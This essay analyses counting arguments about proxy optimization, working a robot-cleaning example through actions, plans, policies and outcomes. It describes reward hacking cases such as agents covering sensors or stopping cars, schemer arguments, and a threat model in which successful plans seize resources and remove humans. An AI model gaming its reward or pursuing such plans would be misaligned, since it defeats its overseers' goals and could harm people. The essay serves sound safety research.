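# Measure dependence in counting arguments about proxy optimization: actions, plans, policies and outcomes

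## How counting arguments about proxies work, and one example counted four ways

An optimizer is a process that searches through possible courses of action, or possible designs, for one that scores well on some quantity. That quantity is nearly always a proxy, meaning a stand-in for something else. A company that wants profitable customers sets up such a process when it pays its sales staff by the number of contracts they sign. A laboratory that wants skilful play does the same when it trains a software agent by rewarding it for points in a game. People who work on AI safety worry about the gap between the proxy and the goal because developers train AI systems on proxies like these, and a capable system may find a way to raise the score without producing the intended result.

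According to a common argument, an optimizer that responds only to the number will probably raise it in a way that does nothing for the intended result, because most of the many ways to raise it do nothing for that result. Philosophers and AI researchers call this kind of reasoning a counting argument. Its strength depends on the claim about "most" ways, which in turn depends on what one counts and how much weight each item gets.

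### Goals, proxies and bypassing options

The goal is what the designer wants to be true of the world, and the proxy is the measurable quantity that the optimizer raises instead. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats the goal and the proxy as two functions, each of which assigns a number to every possible state of the world. The optimizer doesn't know enough to act on the goal function directly, so it can only set a threshold on the proxy and steer the world into states that score at or above it. Only some of those states also score well on the goal.

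An option is whatever one chooses to count, such as a single action, a longer plan, a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) or the state the world ends up in. A bypassing option raises the proxy without achieving the goal. To say how common such options are, one also needs a measure, which assigns a weight to every set of options so that the combined weight of two non-overlapping sets is the sum of their weights. The bypass share is the weight of the bypassing options divided by the weight of all options that raise the proxy. One possible measure gives every option equal weight. If there are B bypassing options and G options that both raise the proxy and achieve the goal, the bypass share under this measure is B/(B+G).

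Real cases of bypassing are easy to find. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) opens with a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting power-ups and ignored the course. In its next example, an evolutionary search that was supposed to produce an oscillator instead produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. People do this too. Some universities rejected their best-qualified applicants to look selective and rise in the ratings. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, researchers call these failures reward hacking. These anecdotes show that bypassing options exist and that optimizers sometimes take them. They don't show what share of the options are bypassing ones, because people don't collect examples of optimizers doing what was intended.

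The general phenomenon is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which Manheim and Garrabrant later refined. Counting arguments about proxies belong with the mechanism they call causal Goodhart, in which the optimizer's intervention changes how the proxy relates to the goal. In one variant, metric manipulation, the optimizer sets the proxy directly and leaves everything else unchanged. Their example is a teacher who changes the grades. The grades rise although nobody has learned anything, and they become useless as a sign of learning.

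Causal Goodhart can occur without anyone making a mistake, since the teacher may fully understand how grades normally come about. This distinguishes it from regressional Goodhart, where the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise that raises it.

Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that height correlates with basketball skill, and takes up basketball. His test for distinguishing causal Goodhart from the other mechanisms is that it disappears if one samples a world in which the proxy is high, without intervening to raise it. Skilled basketball players tend to be tall, but training a short adult until she is skilled will not make her taller. A correlation observed without intervention is therefore poor evidence about what happens once an optimizer can act on the proxy. One has to ask which of the interventions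 available to the optimizer work by way of the goal, and that question leads naturally to counting them.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the counting argument about proxies looks like this:

1. Most of the options that raise the proxy bypass the goal.
2. The optimizer's choice is like a draw from the options that raise the proxy.
3. So the optimizer will probably bypass the goal.

Other arguments in AI safety have the same form but count things other than options. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a short online essay, describes the general form as the argument that a space contains many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have some strong reason to expect a Y. In the essay's main example, the space contains all the goals a superintelligent AI might have, and only a tiny part of it is compatible with human survival. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting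 arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticize a version by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith about schemers, which are AI systems that behave well in training as a means to some later aim of their own. Almost any later aim could motivate that strategy, while a system that earns its reward without scheming needs fairly specific aims. In this sense there are more schemers than non-schemers, and Carlsmith concludes that, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

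Those two arguments count the aims a trained system might develop. The argument about proxies counts things an optimizer might do, or states it might bring about, which are easier to list than aims. It also requires no assumptions about what goes on inside the optimizer.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which examines arguments that AI systems will pursue catastrophic goals, gives the usual ground for concern. Nobody can state human values precisely, so developers often reward agents for proxy goals that can diverge from what people care about. This is a claim about what can happen, and premises 1 and 2 are supposed to show, by counting, that it probably will. The paper also distinguishes an AI whose aims differ somewhat from ours from one that would disempower humanity to get what it wants. An argument for the second conclusion needs misalignment in a much stronger sense.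 Even a large bypass share doesn't establish this, because it measures how many of the options miss the goal, not how badly they miss it.

"Most" in premise 1 means more than half by weight, under some measure. The probabilities of the draw in premise 2 also form a measure on the options. If the two measures agree, the probability of drawing a bypass equals the bypass share, so the conclusion follows. If they differ, the conclusion does not follow, however large the majority in premise 1.

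Belrose and Pope exploit this gap with a parody. A neural network that has memorized its training examples can do anything on new ones, while a network that generalizes has to get them right. The parody concludes that there are vastly more memorizers than generalizers, so we should expect training to produce a memorizer. Belrose and Pope apply this argument to a 2022 experiment by Caballero and colleagues, in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so a function that fits the examples can give any of 19,999 answers to each of the remaining 99,999,008 problems. The proportion of these functions that gets more than half of the unseen problems right was too small for their software to compute. In practice, networks that learn this task do generalize to new problems.

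Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that scored almost perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on fresh ones. So in the parody, premise 1 is true by an enormous margin and the conclusion is false. Premise 2 must therefore be wrong, which means that ordinary training does not draw evenly from the functions that fit the examples.

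A reply in the discussion below the essay defends counting but counts parameter settings instead of functions. Counting functions leads one to expect networks that memorize. Simpler functions, which tend to generalize, correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so they get more weight when the settings are counted. Defending counting this way means accepting that the choice of unit matters enormously. The task is then, rightly, to find a unit related to how training picks a network.

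The essay's author makes a similar point with a biological example in the discussion under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*. Of all the sets of DNA that would yield an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, presumably only a tiny fraction would yield one with legs, and most would yield blobs of brain or something similar. Yet legs are a common result of the selection process that actually produced clever animals. The fractions are guesswork, but the structure of the example is sound.

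Carlsmith finds a weaker version, which he calls the hazy counting argument, more persuasive. He argues that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantive weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. This version is harder to refute because it needs no majority and no exact measure, but it also gives no probability. Belrose and Pope reply that there are "lots of ways" to overfit too, and that researchers who found that thought persuasive turned out to be wrong. Applied to proxies, the hazy version seems like a reasonable reason to check what an optimizer does, but it can't support the "probably" in the conclusion above.

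### Indifference and Bertrand's chord

One possible reason to accept premise 2 is that the optimizer picks more or less evenly among the options that raise the proxy. That is an empirical claim and needs evidence about the optimizer in question. More often the reason is ignorance. We know of nothing that favours one option over another, so we treat them as equally likely. This is the principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (Shackel, 2007) quotes his formulation, in which alternatives have equal probability when there is "no known reason" for asserting one of them rather than another.

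The principle gives the right answers for dice, which is where most people meet it. But as Belrose and Pope point out, manufacturers build dice to land evenly on their six faces. The principle works for dice because they are built that way, so its success there is weak evidence that ignorance alone can generate correct probabilities.

The classic difficulty comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who published it in a textbook on probability in the late 1880s. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a chord of the circle at random. How likely is it that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? If the circle has radius 1, a chord at distance d from the centre has length 2√(1 − d²), and the side of the triangle has length √3. The chord is longer exactly when d is less than 1/2. So the question comes down to how one spreads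 probability over d, and Bertrand gave three ways of doing it:

- Choose the two endpoints at random on the circle. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on one endpoint. The chord is longer if the other endpoint lands on the arc between the two remaining corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Choose a radius, then choose a point on it at random, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. Half of the points are within 1/2 of the centre. The probability is 1/2.
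- Choose the midpoint of the chord at random anywhere in the disc. The midpoints within 1/2 of the centre fill a smaller disc with a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method is uniform over one thing (endpoints, distances or areas) and therefore not uniform over the others. Bertrand concluded, as translated in Norton's *Problems for Probability*, that "None of the three is wrong, none is correct, the question is badly posed." Later writers have tried to single out one of the answers as correct, but whether any of them succeeded is disputed.

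Indifference can give conflicting probabilities even when there are finitely many possibilities. A circle has infinitely many chords, but an agent with a handful of actions and a deadline has finitely many plans, and the same problem can arise. Norton describes two coins on display and asks how likely it is that both show heads. If the possibilities are no heads, one head and two heads, indifference gives 1/3. If they are listed coin by coin, there are four arrangements, and indifference gives 1/4. The second answer is right for coins tossed fairly and independently, because tossing them that way makes the four arrangements equally likely. But the example doesn't say that the coins were tossed. A collector who wanted visitors to see both faces would always display one head and one tail.

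The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) quotes a diagnosis by Terrence Fine that applies to both the chord and the coins. Someone who is truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is equally ignorant about combinations and subdivisions of them, yet the principle of indifference assigns different probabilities depending on which of these one applies it to. The encyclopedia also gives an example from physics, where there are three standard ways to compute how particles distribute themselves over states. Each applies indifference to a different subdivision of the same arrangements. Photons follow one, electrons follow another, and no known particle follows the third. Physicists could not have worked out which particle follows which count by reasoning alone.

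*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* applies the lesson to AI, arguing that "random" has no meaning until one knows something about the sampling process. The essay compares choosing a unit to choosing a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, so someone who knew only that map would be confident and wrong about their areas. The author grants in the discussion that counting arguments supply some evidence, but less of it the more the count differs from how developers actually train the systems.

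A commenter there grants that no unit is privileged, but objects that nearly every reasonable unit gives friendly goals a tiny share of the space unless one builds very specific information into the choice. A participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay similarly says that one always needs some measure, and that most goals come out misaligned under all the reasonable ones. The reply to the first objection is that it is "a counting argument about counting arguments" and so inherits the original problem. That reply is fair, but if many quite different units did agree, their agreement would still be informative. One can test for such agreement in a small case, and the proxy argument offers cases small enough to check completely.

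### A robot, a mop and a sensor

A robot's job is to clean a floor. The floor starts dirty, and a sensor monitoring it reads "dirty". At each of five time steps, the robot mops, covers the sensor, or waits. Mopping at any two steps cleans the floor, which then stays clean. Once the robot covers the sensor, the sensor stays covered, and covering it again has no effect. The sensor reads "clean" if the floor is clean or the sensor is covered. The goal is a clean floor, and the proxy is the sensor's reading. An option bypasses the goal if the final reading is "clean" but the floor is dirty.

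Covering is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, because it sets the reading without changing the floor. Mopping changes the reading by cleaning the floor. The robot example is invented and small enough to count by hand. Its numbers illustrate a logical point and are not evidence about real machines.

One could count at least four things. A primitive action is the smallest choice that the robot's interface allows at one time step, and there are three of them. The natural test for an action is whether it changes the reading immediately when the robot takes it as its first step. A plan is a fixed sequence of primitive actions, here five of them. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state, including states that the robot never reaches. Here a state records how far the mopping has got (no mop yet, one mop, or clean) and whether the cover is on, which makes six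 states. The policies below depend only on the current state, not on the time step. An outcome is the state in which the run ends.

Every option in the following table has equal weight within its own row.

| What one counts | Options that raise the proxy | Bypassing options | Bypass share | Share if any cover counts as a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First actions that change the reading at once | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 of 1 (100%) |
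| Plans | 237 | 106 | 45% | 211 of 237 (89%) |
| Policies that depend only on the current state | 405 | 270 | 67% | 351 of 405 (87%) |
| Outcomes | 4 | 2 | 50% | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The plan count is easy to verify. With three choices at each of five steps there are 3⁵ = 243 plans. Sort them by the state in which they end:

| Floor | Cover | Number of plans | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty, no mop | Off | 1 | Five waits |
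| Dirty, one mop | Off | 5 | One mop at any of five steps, waits elsewhere |
| Dirty, no mop | On | 31 | 2⁵ ways to fill the steps with covers and waits, less the one with no cover |
| Dirty, one mop | On | 75 | Five places for the mop, times 2⁴ − 1 ways to fill the other four steps with at least one cover |
| Clean | Off | 26 | 2⁵ ways to fill the steps with mops and waits, less the six with fewer than two mops |
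| Clean | On | 105 | The remainder of the 243 |

Only the six plans in the two rows with a dirty floor and no cover leave the reading at "dirty". The other 237 raise the proxy. Of these, 31 + 75 = 106, or about 45%, end with a dirty floor under a covered sensor, and the other 131 end with a clean floor.

The last row requires a decision about how to classify the 105 plans in which the robot mops at least twice and also covers the sensor at some point. The floor is clean, and the cover makes no difference to the final reading. Since the goal is only a clean floor, these plans achieve it, and they are listed that way in the main column of the table. A designer who also wants the sensor to keep working tomorrow would count any cover as damage and every run that includes one as a bypass. Under that rule the 105 plans become bypasses, which brings the total to 211 of 237. The other shares also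 increase, except the share for first actions, which cannot go any higher. Choosing between the rules means choosing what the goal is, and that choice comes before any question about units. It matters a great deal in this example because so many plans both clean the floor and cover the sensor.

On the first set of shares, premise 1 ("Most of the options that raise the proxy bypass the goal") is true of first actions and policies. It is false of plans, and also of outcomes, which split exactly evenly. The robot, the room, the sensor and the goal are the same in every row.

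Each row is also the right count for some particular program. Suppose a program picks five actions at random, runs them, and starts afresh until a run ends with the reading at "clean". It will stop on a bypassing plan with probability 106/237. If it picks a random policy instead of random actions, the probability becomes 2/3. A program that looks one step ahead and takes whichever action changes the reading immediately will cover the sensor every time. Premise 2 can therefore be true in a different way for each of these programs, and each way requires a different count in premise 1. The count and the optimizer must come from the same row.

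The claim that reasonable units agree fails under the looser rule, where the shares fall on both sides of one half. It holds in this example under the stricter rule, where every share is at least 75%, so "most" is correct for all four rows. Whether units agree therefore depends on the case. Even under the stricter rule, other units might not agree, because the four rows are only four of the ways to divide up what the robot can do.

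### Splitting options

Suppose a count finds B bypassing options and G other options that raise the proxy, with neither number zero. Now describe the options in more detail, so that each bypassing option becomes a separate options and each of the others becomes b. If all the new options get equal weight, the bypass share changes from B/(B+G) to

aB/(aB + bG).

The finer description changes the odds of a bypass from B:G to aB:bG, multiplying them by a/b. Since a/b can be any positive fraction, the share can be any fraction strictly between 0 and 1. For whole numbers 0 < p < q, the share is p/q when a = pG and b = (q − p)B, because aB is then pBG and the total, aB + bG, is qBG.

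For the robot's outcomes, B and G are both 2. A dirty floor can have many patterns of dirt, but a clean floor has none. If we distinguish 99 patterns of dirt for each bypassing outcome, 198 of the 200 outcomes are bypassing, a share of 99%. If we instead distinguish 99 positions where the robot could have stood when the floor became clean, we split only the outcomes in which it became clean, and the bypassing share is 2 out of 200, or 1%. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither is especially far-fetched. The first resembles an idea that informal versions of the argument depend heavily on, that there are many more ways for things to go wrong than to go right.

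If some options split into more copies than others, the formula still holds with a and b as averages, and in this form it connects the rows of the robot's table. The two bypassing outcomes correspond to 31 and 75 plans, an average of 53. The two with a clean floor correspond to 26 and 105, an average of 65.5. With a = 53 and b = 65.5, the formula gives a share of 106/237. For policies, the averages are 135 and 67.5, and the share is 2/3. Going from one unit to another is therefore a kind of splitting, at rates that depend on how the robot's actions lead to its end states.

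Trivial changes to the robot's equipment have the same effect. If the robot has two rolls of tape for covering the sensor, one red and one blue, and using each counts as a separate action, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 plans. Of these, 3⁵ + 5 × 3⁴ = 648 include fewer than two moppings. Six of those leave the reading at "dirty", so 642 of the 1,018 plans that raise the proxy bypass the goal. The second roll raises the share from 45% to 63%, which makes premise 1 true of plans. If the robot instead has one roll of tape and two mops, and any two moppings with either mop clean the floor, the same method gives 181 plans out of 1,013 that bypass the goal, or 18%.

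Shackel makes a similar but more abstract argument about the chord. A set of chords has no natural measure, so one has to get a measure by matching chords to something measurable, such as points in a disc. This can be done in infinitely many ways, and he thinks it likely that for any number between 0 and 1, some matching would make that number the probability of a longer chord. For finite sets of options, the splitting formula proves the corresponding claim for fractions, and unequal weights extend it to irrational numbers.

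Splitting options cannot change the share if none of the options that raise the proxy bypass the goal, or if all of them do, which is why B and G had to be above zero. The share stays at 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The robot's first actions are an example of the second case, because only covering changes the reading at once. Counting twenty colours of tape separately would give twenty bypassing actions out of twenty.

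## Counting single actions

The 100% bypass share for the robot's first actions is less reliable than it looks because it depends on what the designer listed as an action, the state where the count starts, and the length of a time step. It also gives no weight to actions that help only later.

### What makes an action primitive

Philosophers have tried to identify the actions that people do without first doing something else or using some other means. Arthur Danto called these basic actions in 1963. He defined an action as basic for an agent if no other action of that agent ever causes it. Moving a stone, for example, isn't basic for someone who moves it by pushing. *Basic Action*, in A Companion to Metaphysics, gives Danto's definition and then rejects it.

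Later philosophers separated several senses of "basic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates them with a baseball pitcher, who may be unable to move his hands exactly as the pitch requires unless he is throwing. He knows of nothing simpler he could do to produce the pitch, so it is basic in one sense, though not in another, because he still pitches by moving his hands.

Donald Davidson's 1971 essay "Agency" treats bodily movements as the basic actions: "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". On his view, someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar has performed one action with three descriptions. Alvin Goldman and others hold that different properties make different actions, so the same episode contains three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the awkward consequence that a man who pumps water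 at noon while smiling has performed three different pumpings. The splitting problem therefore recurs, because anyone who counts this way can get more actions out of the same event by adding detail to the description.

Which actions are basic also varies between people and changes with practice. Small (2018), in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, quotes the example of a pianist who once played C sharp by moving her fingers in a certain way and now simply plays it. He also discusses Michael Thompson's argument that no action is the smallest. If I intentionally push a stone along a path, I also intentionally push it to the halfway point, and to the point halfway to that, and so on. Critics reply that I don't push it to the halfway point intentionally, because I don't care whether it passes through there. Small leaves open whether such replies succeed. If they fail, there are no smallest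 human actions to count.

Reinforcement learning avoids the dispute because an engineer lists the primitive actions in an action set, and the agent chooses one at each time step. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses four simulated environments with very different action sets. One agent sets the acceleration of each self-driving car on a highway, another chooses an insulin dose for diabetes every five minutes, and a third plays the Atari game Riverraid by choosing among eighteen movements and shots. In an epidemic simulation, the agent decides once a day whether to raise, lower or keep the current stage of social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each of these three choices is a single entry in the action set, but it isn't basic in the philosophers' sense, because a real city government could only carry it out by doing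 many other things. For a language model, a primitive action is usually a token, a short piece of text.

The list of actions can favour a bypass before any learning starts. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a cleaning robot much like the one in our example. It moves around a grid of 25 squares with six actions: four directions, "vacuum" and "cover". Spreading a rug over dirt would take a person several movements, but it takes the robot one action once it is standing on the dirt. To dispose of the dirt properly, the robot has to pick it up, travel to a bin and deposit it.

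### The starting state

The 100% figure applies only to the robot's first step. One could instead count every state-action pair. The robot with the mop has six states and three actions, which makes 18 pairs. Three of them turn the reading from "dirty" to "clean": covering the sensor before mopping at all, covering it after mopping once, and mopping for the second time. The first two leave the floor dirty, so the bypass share is 2/3.

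That figure gives the three pairs equal weight, although a robot wouldn't encounter them equally often. If it chooses each of its five actions at random, all 243 plans are equally likely. The reading first turns "clean" when the robot covers the sensor before any mopping in 121 plans, when it covers the sensor after mopping once in 58, and when it mops a second time in 58. Weighted this way, the share due to covering the sensor is 179/237, or about 76%. Only 106 of those 179 plans end with a dirty floor. In the other 73, the robot finishes the mopping after covering the sensor.

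Researchers still use the single state-action pair as a unit. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as the existence of a pair whose proxy reward is far above its true reward. Whether such a pair exists doesn't depend on any weights, but the definition also covers pairs that no agent ever reaches. To measure how misaligned a policy is, the paper averages the gap between the two rewards over the pairs the policy visits. The weights in this average come from the agent's behaviour, which a simple count of actions ignores.

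### The length of a step

Suppose an engineer divides the robot's time steps into shorter ones. Covering the sensor still takes one step, but each of the two moppings now takes n steps, and partial moppings add up. The floor passes through 2n dirty stages before it is clean. The robot can cover the sensor at any of them, but only the last bit of mopping changes the reading. The share over all states is therefore

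2n/(2n + 1),

which is 2/3 when n = 1 and about 95% when n = 10. If mopping is quick and covering takes n steps, the share is 2/(n + 2), or about 17% when n = 10. If both take n steps, it stays at 2/3. In the cases with slow covering, no first action changes the reading at all, so the count from the starting state has nothing to divide by.

Finer motor commands have the same effect. If there are ten ways to grip the mop and one way to lay the cover, the share over the original six states is 1/6. If there are ten ways to lay the cover and one way to grip the mop, it is 20/21. The original 2/3 came from giving each job one command and one time step, which neither the floor nor the sensor required.

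The length of the time step also affects what random behaviour achieves. In an example from *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021), an agent moves left or right along a line at a fixed speed for two units of time. It earns a reward only if it ends up at least one unit from where it started. If it picks a direction at random eight times, its chance of a reward is about 29%. If it picks forty times over the same period, the chance is about 0.2%, because the lefts and rights mostly cancel out. The chance approaches zero as the steps get shorter. Something the agent can do in a single short step, such as covering a sensor, becomes more likely because the agent has more opportunities to do it. So when steps are short, giving every action equal weight at every step favours results that take one action over results that take sustained effort.

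Comparing single actions stops being useful when time steps are very short. Many reinforcement learning systems estimate a value for each action in each state, which is the total reward expected after taking it. According to *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019), these values all approach the value of the state itself as the time step shrinks, because an action that lasts a millisecond changes almost nothing before the agent can choose again. The argument assumes that the world changes continuously, so it wouldn't apply to a cover that drops into place instantly and stays there.

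### Actions that pay off later

The first mopping doesn't change the robot's reading, so a count of actions that immediately raise the proxy excludes it. The count includes only the second mopping, even though that would have achieved nothing without the first.

Osei's environment has a more serious version of this problem. Its sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so the proxy rises both when the robot covers dirt and when it picks dirt up. The true reward comes only later, when the robot puts the dirt in the bin, so no action that raises the proxy changes the true reward at that moment. Taken literally, the single-action count therefore gives a bypass share of 100%, even for a robot that delivers every piece of dirt. But whether picking up dirt is a bypass depends on what the robot does next. Osei compared two hand-written programs on 20 random layouts, one that always covered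 dirt and one that always delivered it. Their average sensor scores were almost identical, at 24.0 and 23.9, but their true rewards were 0 and 3.6.

Engineers often deal with delayed rewards by rewarding progress. Osei's robot gets a small bonus for moving closer to the next dirt or to the bin, and loses it for moving away. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that bonuses of this form don't change which policy is best, but they do change which single actions look good. Suppose the robot with the mop gets one point when the reading turns "clean" and an extra half point for its first mopping. It loses the half point when the floor becomes clean or the run ends, so the total for every plan is the same as before. But a program that chooses with equal probability among the actions that immediately raise its score now starts by mopping half the time, when before it never did. The bonus therefore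 changes a single-action count but makes no difference to an optimizer that plans the whole run.

### An experiment on action grain

Pan and colleagues directly tested the effect of finer actions. In one version of their traffic task, cars on a ramp try to merge onto a highway. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. The agents with larger neural networks learned to raise the average by stopping their cars on the ramp. The highway cars, which outnumbered those on the ramp, then never had to slow down, while the people on the ramp stayed stuck.

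To test the effect of action grain, Pan and colleagues kept the network size fixed and rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of ε. For example, if the permitted range were from −2 to 2, ε = 1 would leave five choices and ε = 0.5 would leave nine. As the choices became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues don't specify which of their four traffic proxies they used here, so the agent may not have been stopping cars on the ramp.

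This is good evidence that the grain of the actions affects what an optimizer finds, because the simulator and the network size stayed the same and the agent settled on behaviour that was worse for the goal. It doesn't show that finer actions raised the bypass share, which nobody measured. Finer rounding also changes the options themselves, since halving ε lets the agent keep every acceleration it had and adds new ones in between. Pan and colleagues treat an agent with more precise actions as more capable.

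The flat proxy reward is some evidence against that explanation, since one would expect a more capable agent to score higher on what it was trained to maximize. But finer control could also have allowed new behaviour that earned the same score and did more harm. A better test for a counting argument would give the agent duplicate actions, like the robot's second roll of tape, which change the count without changing what the agent can do.

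The experiment seems to have no published replication, though later work has reused the traffic task for other purposes. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the agent again stops its car on the ramp, and commute times there grow without limit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the task's action as ten continuous numbers. Allowing five values for each number would give about 9.8 million possible actions at every step, and allowing nine would give about 3.5 billion. Even though these are single actions, nobody could list them all or say without a lot of simulation which ones bypass the goal.

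### Optimizers that choose one action at a time

A single-action count describes a program that looks one step ahead and picks with equal probability among the actions that immediately raise the proxy. The count has to cover the states the program reaches. If the program takes the action with the largest immediate gain, the number of other actions that also raise the proxy makes no difference, except when there are ties. A recommender system that chooses each item only for the next click is close to this.

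Most reinforcement learning agents look further ahead. They multiply a reward that is k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so rewards beyond the next step have no weight only when γ = 0. Osei used 0.95, at which a reward ten steps away keeps about 60% of its value. Her agent, trained on the proxy, ended up covering dirt twice and delivering none. This appears to support the single-action count, but an agent that looks far ahead would also prefer covering, because it raises the score faster. The robot can carry only one piece of dirt, so after picking one up it must visit the bin before it can pick up another.

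The study is also small, with only one training layout, and its reported gains are slightly inconsistent. Osei trained a second agent with a penalty for covering dirt or failing to deliver it. Both agents finish with a sensor score of 23 on the same layout, but the paper lists a gain of 2 for one and 3 for the other.

Single actions do matter while an agent is exploring. Osei's agent starts by choosing among its six actions at random and gradually relies more on what it has learned. During the random phase, the program actually gives each action equal weight, so adding a second "cover" action to the list would raise the chance of choosing to cover from one in six to two in seven. Osei argues that an agent exploring at random easily finds covering but is unlikely to find the whole chain of pickup, travel and delivery in time. She therefore gave the penalized agent recorded examples of honest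 cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote those examples in the agent's memory, and its deliveries fell back towards the level of the agent trained on the proxy alone, even though the penalty was still in place.

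## Counting plans

The robot's first mopping matters in a count of plans because each sequence of actions runs to its end before it is classified. Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) contains the best-known argument about AI that counts plans. It lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a broad ability to do science, will end in catastrophe.

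### The random-plan argument

Bensinger imagines drawing a random plan, weighted by length, from all the plans writable in any existing formal language. We know only that carrying it out would achieve some extremely hard technological aim, such as fast whole-brain emulation (a detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer). He claims that executing such a plan would almost certainly kill everyone. He thinks the danger lies in the action sequences themselves, whoever produces them, and he counts thoughts and text outputs as actions.

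The technological aim is the proxy here. The goal includes people staying alive, so a lethal plan that succeeds is a bypass. Bensinger's first premise is that the bypass share is close to 1 when each plan's weight depends on its length. He argues that a task this hard usually requires so much new knowledge and technology that whoever completes it could also do many other dangerous things. He also argues that a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps for gathering resources and removing threats. He counts people as both, since our bodies, food and air could be used as raw material, and we could build a rival AI. He grants that some successful plans are safe, but thinks the vast majority are not.

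His second premise is that machine learning is on track to produce things that are more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilization of people as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann. In a footnote he concedes that "neither is a particularly good approximation" for machine learning systems. He argues that people have been able to trust plans so far because the plans were weak or came from human brains, and he expects neither to be true of future AI plans.

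This premise is weaker than the one the general argument depends on, which is that the optimizer's choice is like a draw from the options. A system's plans could resemble random plans more than they resemble human plans and still differ from random plans in whether they kill people. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that AI plans will be as safe as human plans have been, but it doesn't support a probability close to 1 that they will kill people.

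Bensinger describes his first premise as the instrumental convergence thesis applied to plans. The usual thesis is that most aims an AI might have would give it a reason to acquire the same things, such as resources and power. Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, points out that "most" in Bensinger's premise refers to plans instead of aims, and he calls this claim success-conditioned convergence. Because the two claims count different things, evidence for one need not support the other.

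Even the usual thesis is disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This somewhat supports Bensinger's argument, since only a very capable system could complete the kind of task he has in mind.

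### Does success favour lethal plans?

One commenter under the post doubts that a plan that succeeds is likely to be lethal. A plan that begins by taking over the world may work in many slightly different versions, because it leaves little to chance. But it may also take longer to write down than a plan that simply builds the emulation, in which case weighting by length gives it less weight.

Suppose, for example, that each extra bit in a plan halves its weight. If the takeover steps need 10 extra bits, they divide the plan's weight by 1,024. Learning that a plan succeeds multiplies its weight by its chance of success, so the plan with the takeover steps ends up with more weight than the shorter plan only if those steps make success more than 1,024 times as likely. If the shorter plan already had a 1% chance of success, no added steps could make success more than 100 times as likely. That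 could outweigh the penalty for six extra bits (a factor of 64) but not seven (a factor of 128).

Suppose that no complete plan is the beginning of another, and that the first n bits of a plan guarantee success. Then all the ways of continuing those n bits, however many there are, have a combined weight of at most 2⁻ⁿ, the weight of a single n-bit plan.

None of this shows that safe plans have more weight, since nobody knows how long the plans would be. A safe plan might need a long list of precautions that a lethal plan omits.

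Another commenter expects the short plans that work to look like "run this program, then do what it says", where the program creates a very powerful AI. On this view the argument is close to circular, because the random plan is lethal only if the AI it creates is. Someone replied in the thread that this adds a step to the explanation without making the argument circular. The reply is right about the logic, but if most short plans that work do take this form, the first premise depends on what short AI programs tend to do, which is the point in dispute.

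The first commenter also asks how the AI would choose. If it takes the plan with the highest chance of success, a takeover looks attractive. If it takes the first plan that seems good enough, the result depends on the order in which it thinks of plans. Turner's reply centres on this question. He describes an AI as a function that picks one plan from the set of possible plans, and says that people who locate the danger "in the task itself" implicitly assume a function that picks the plan most likely to succeed. Such a function ignores how many other plans there are. Weighting plans by length and discarding the failures is a different function, which he also considers an assumption about how AIs choose plans.

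Turner says that the world determines the alignment tax, which is how much success probability an AI gives up by restricting itself to safe plans. If no safe plan can succeed, the danger comes from the task, whatever the AI is like. This is the case when the robot has only one time step, because covering the sensor is then the only way to raise the proxy. With two or more steps it can mop twice, so the tax is zero, and whether it bypasses the goal depends entirely on how it chooses. Turner still allows that advanced AI systems optimized hard for success might choose dangerous plans, partly because there are so many such plans.

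### Does training sample plans this way?

Quintin Pope, who later worked with Belrose on the essay about counting arguments, objected to an earlier version of the argument on Twitter. He said that stochastic gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks, is nothing like drawing at random from all the parameter settings with low error. The method repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters a little in a direction that reduces its errors.

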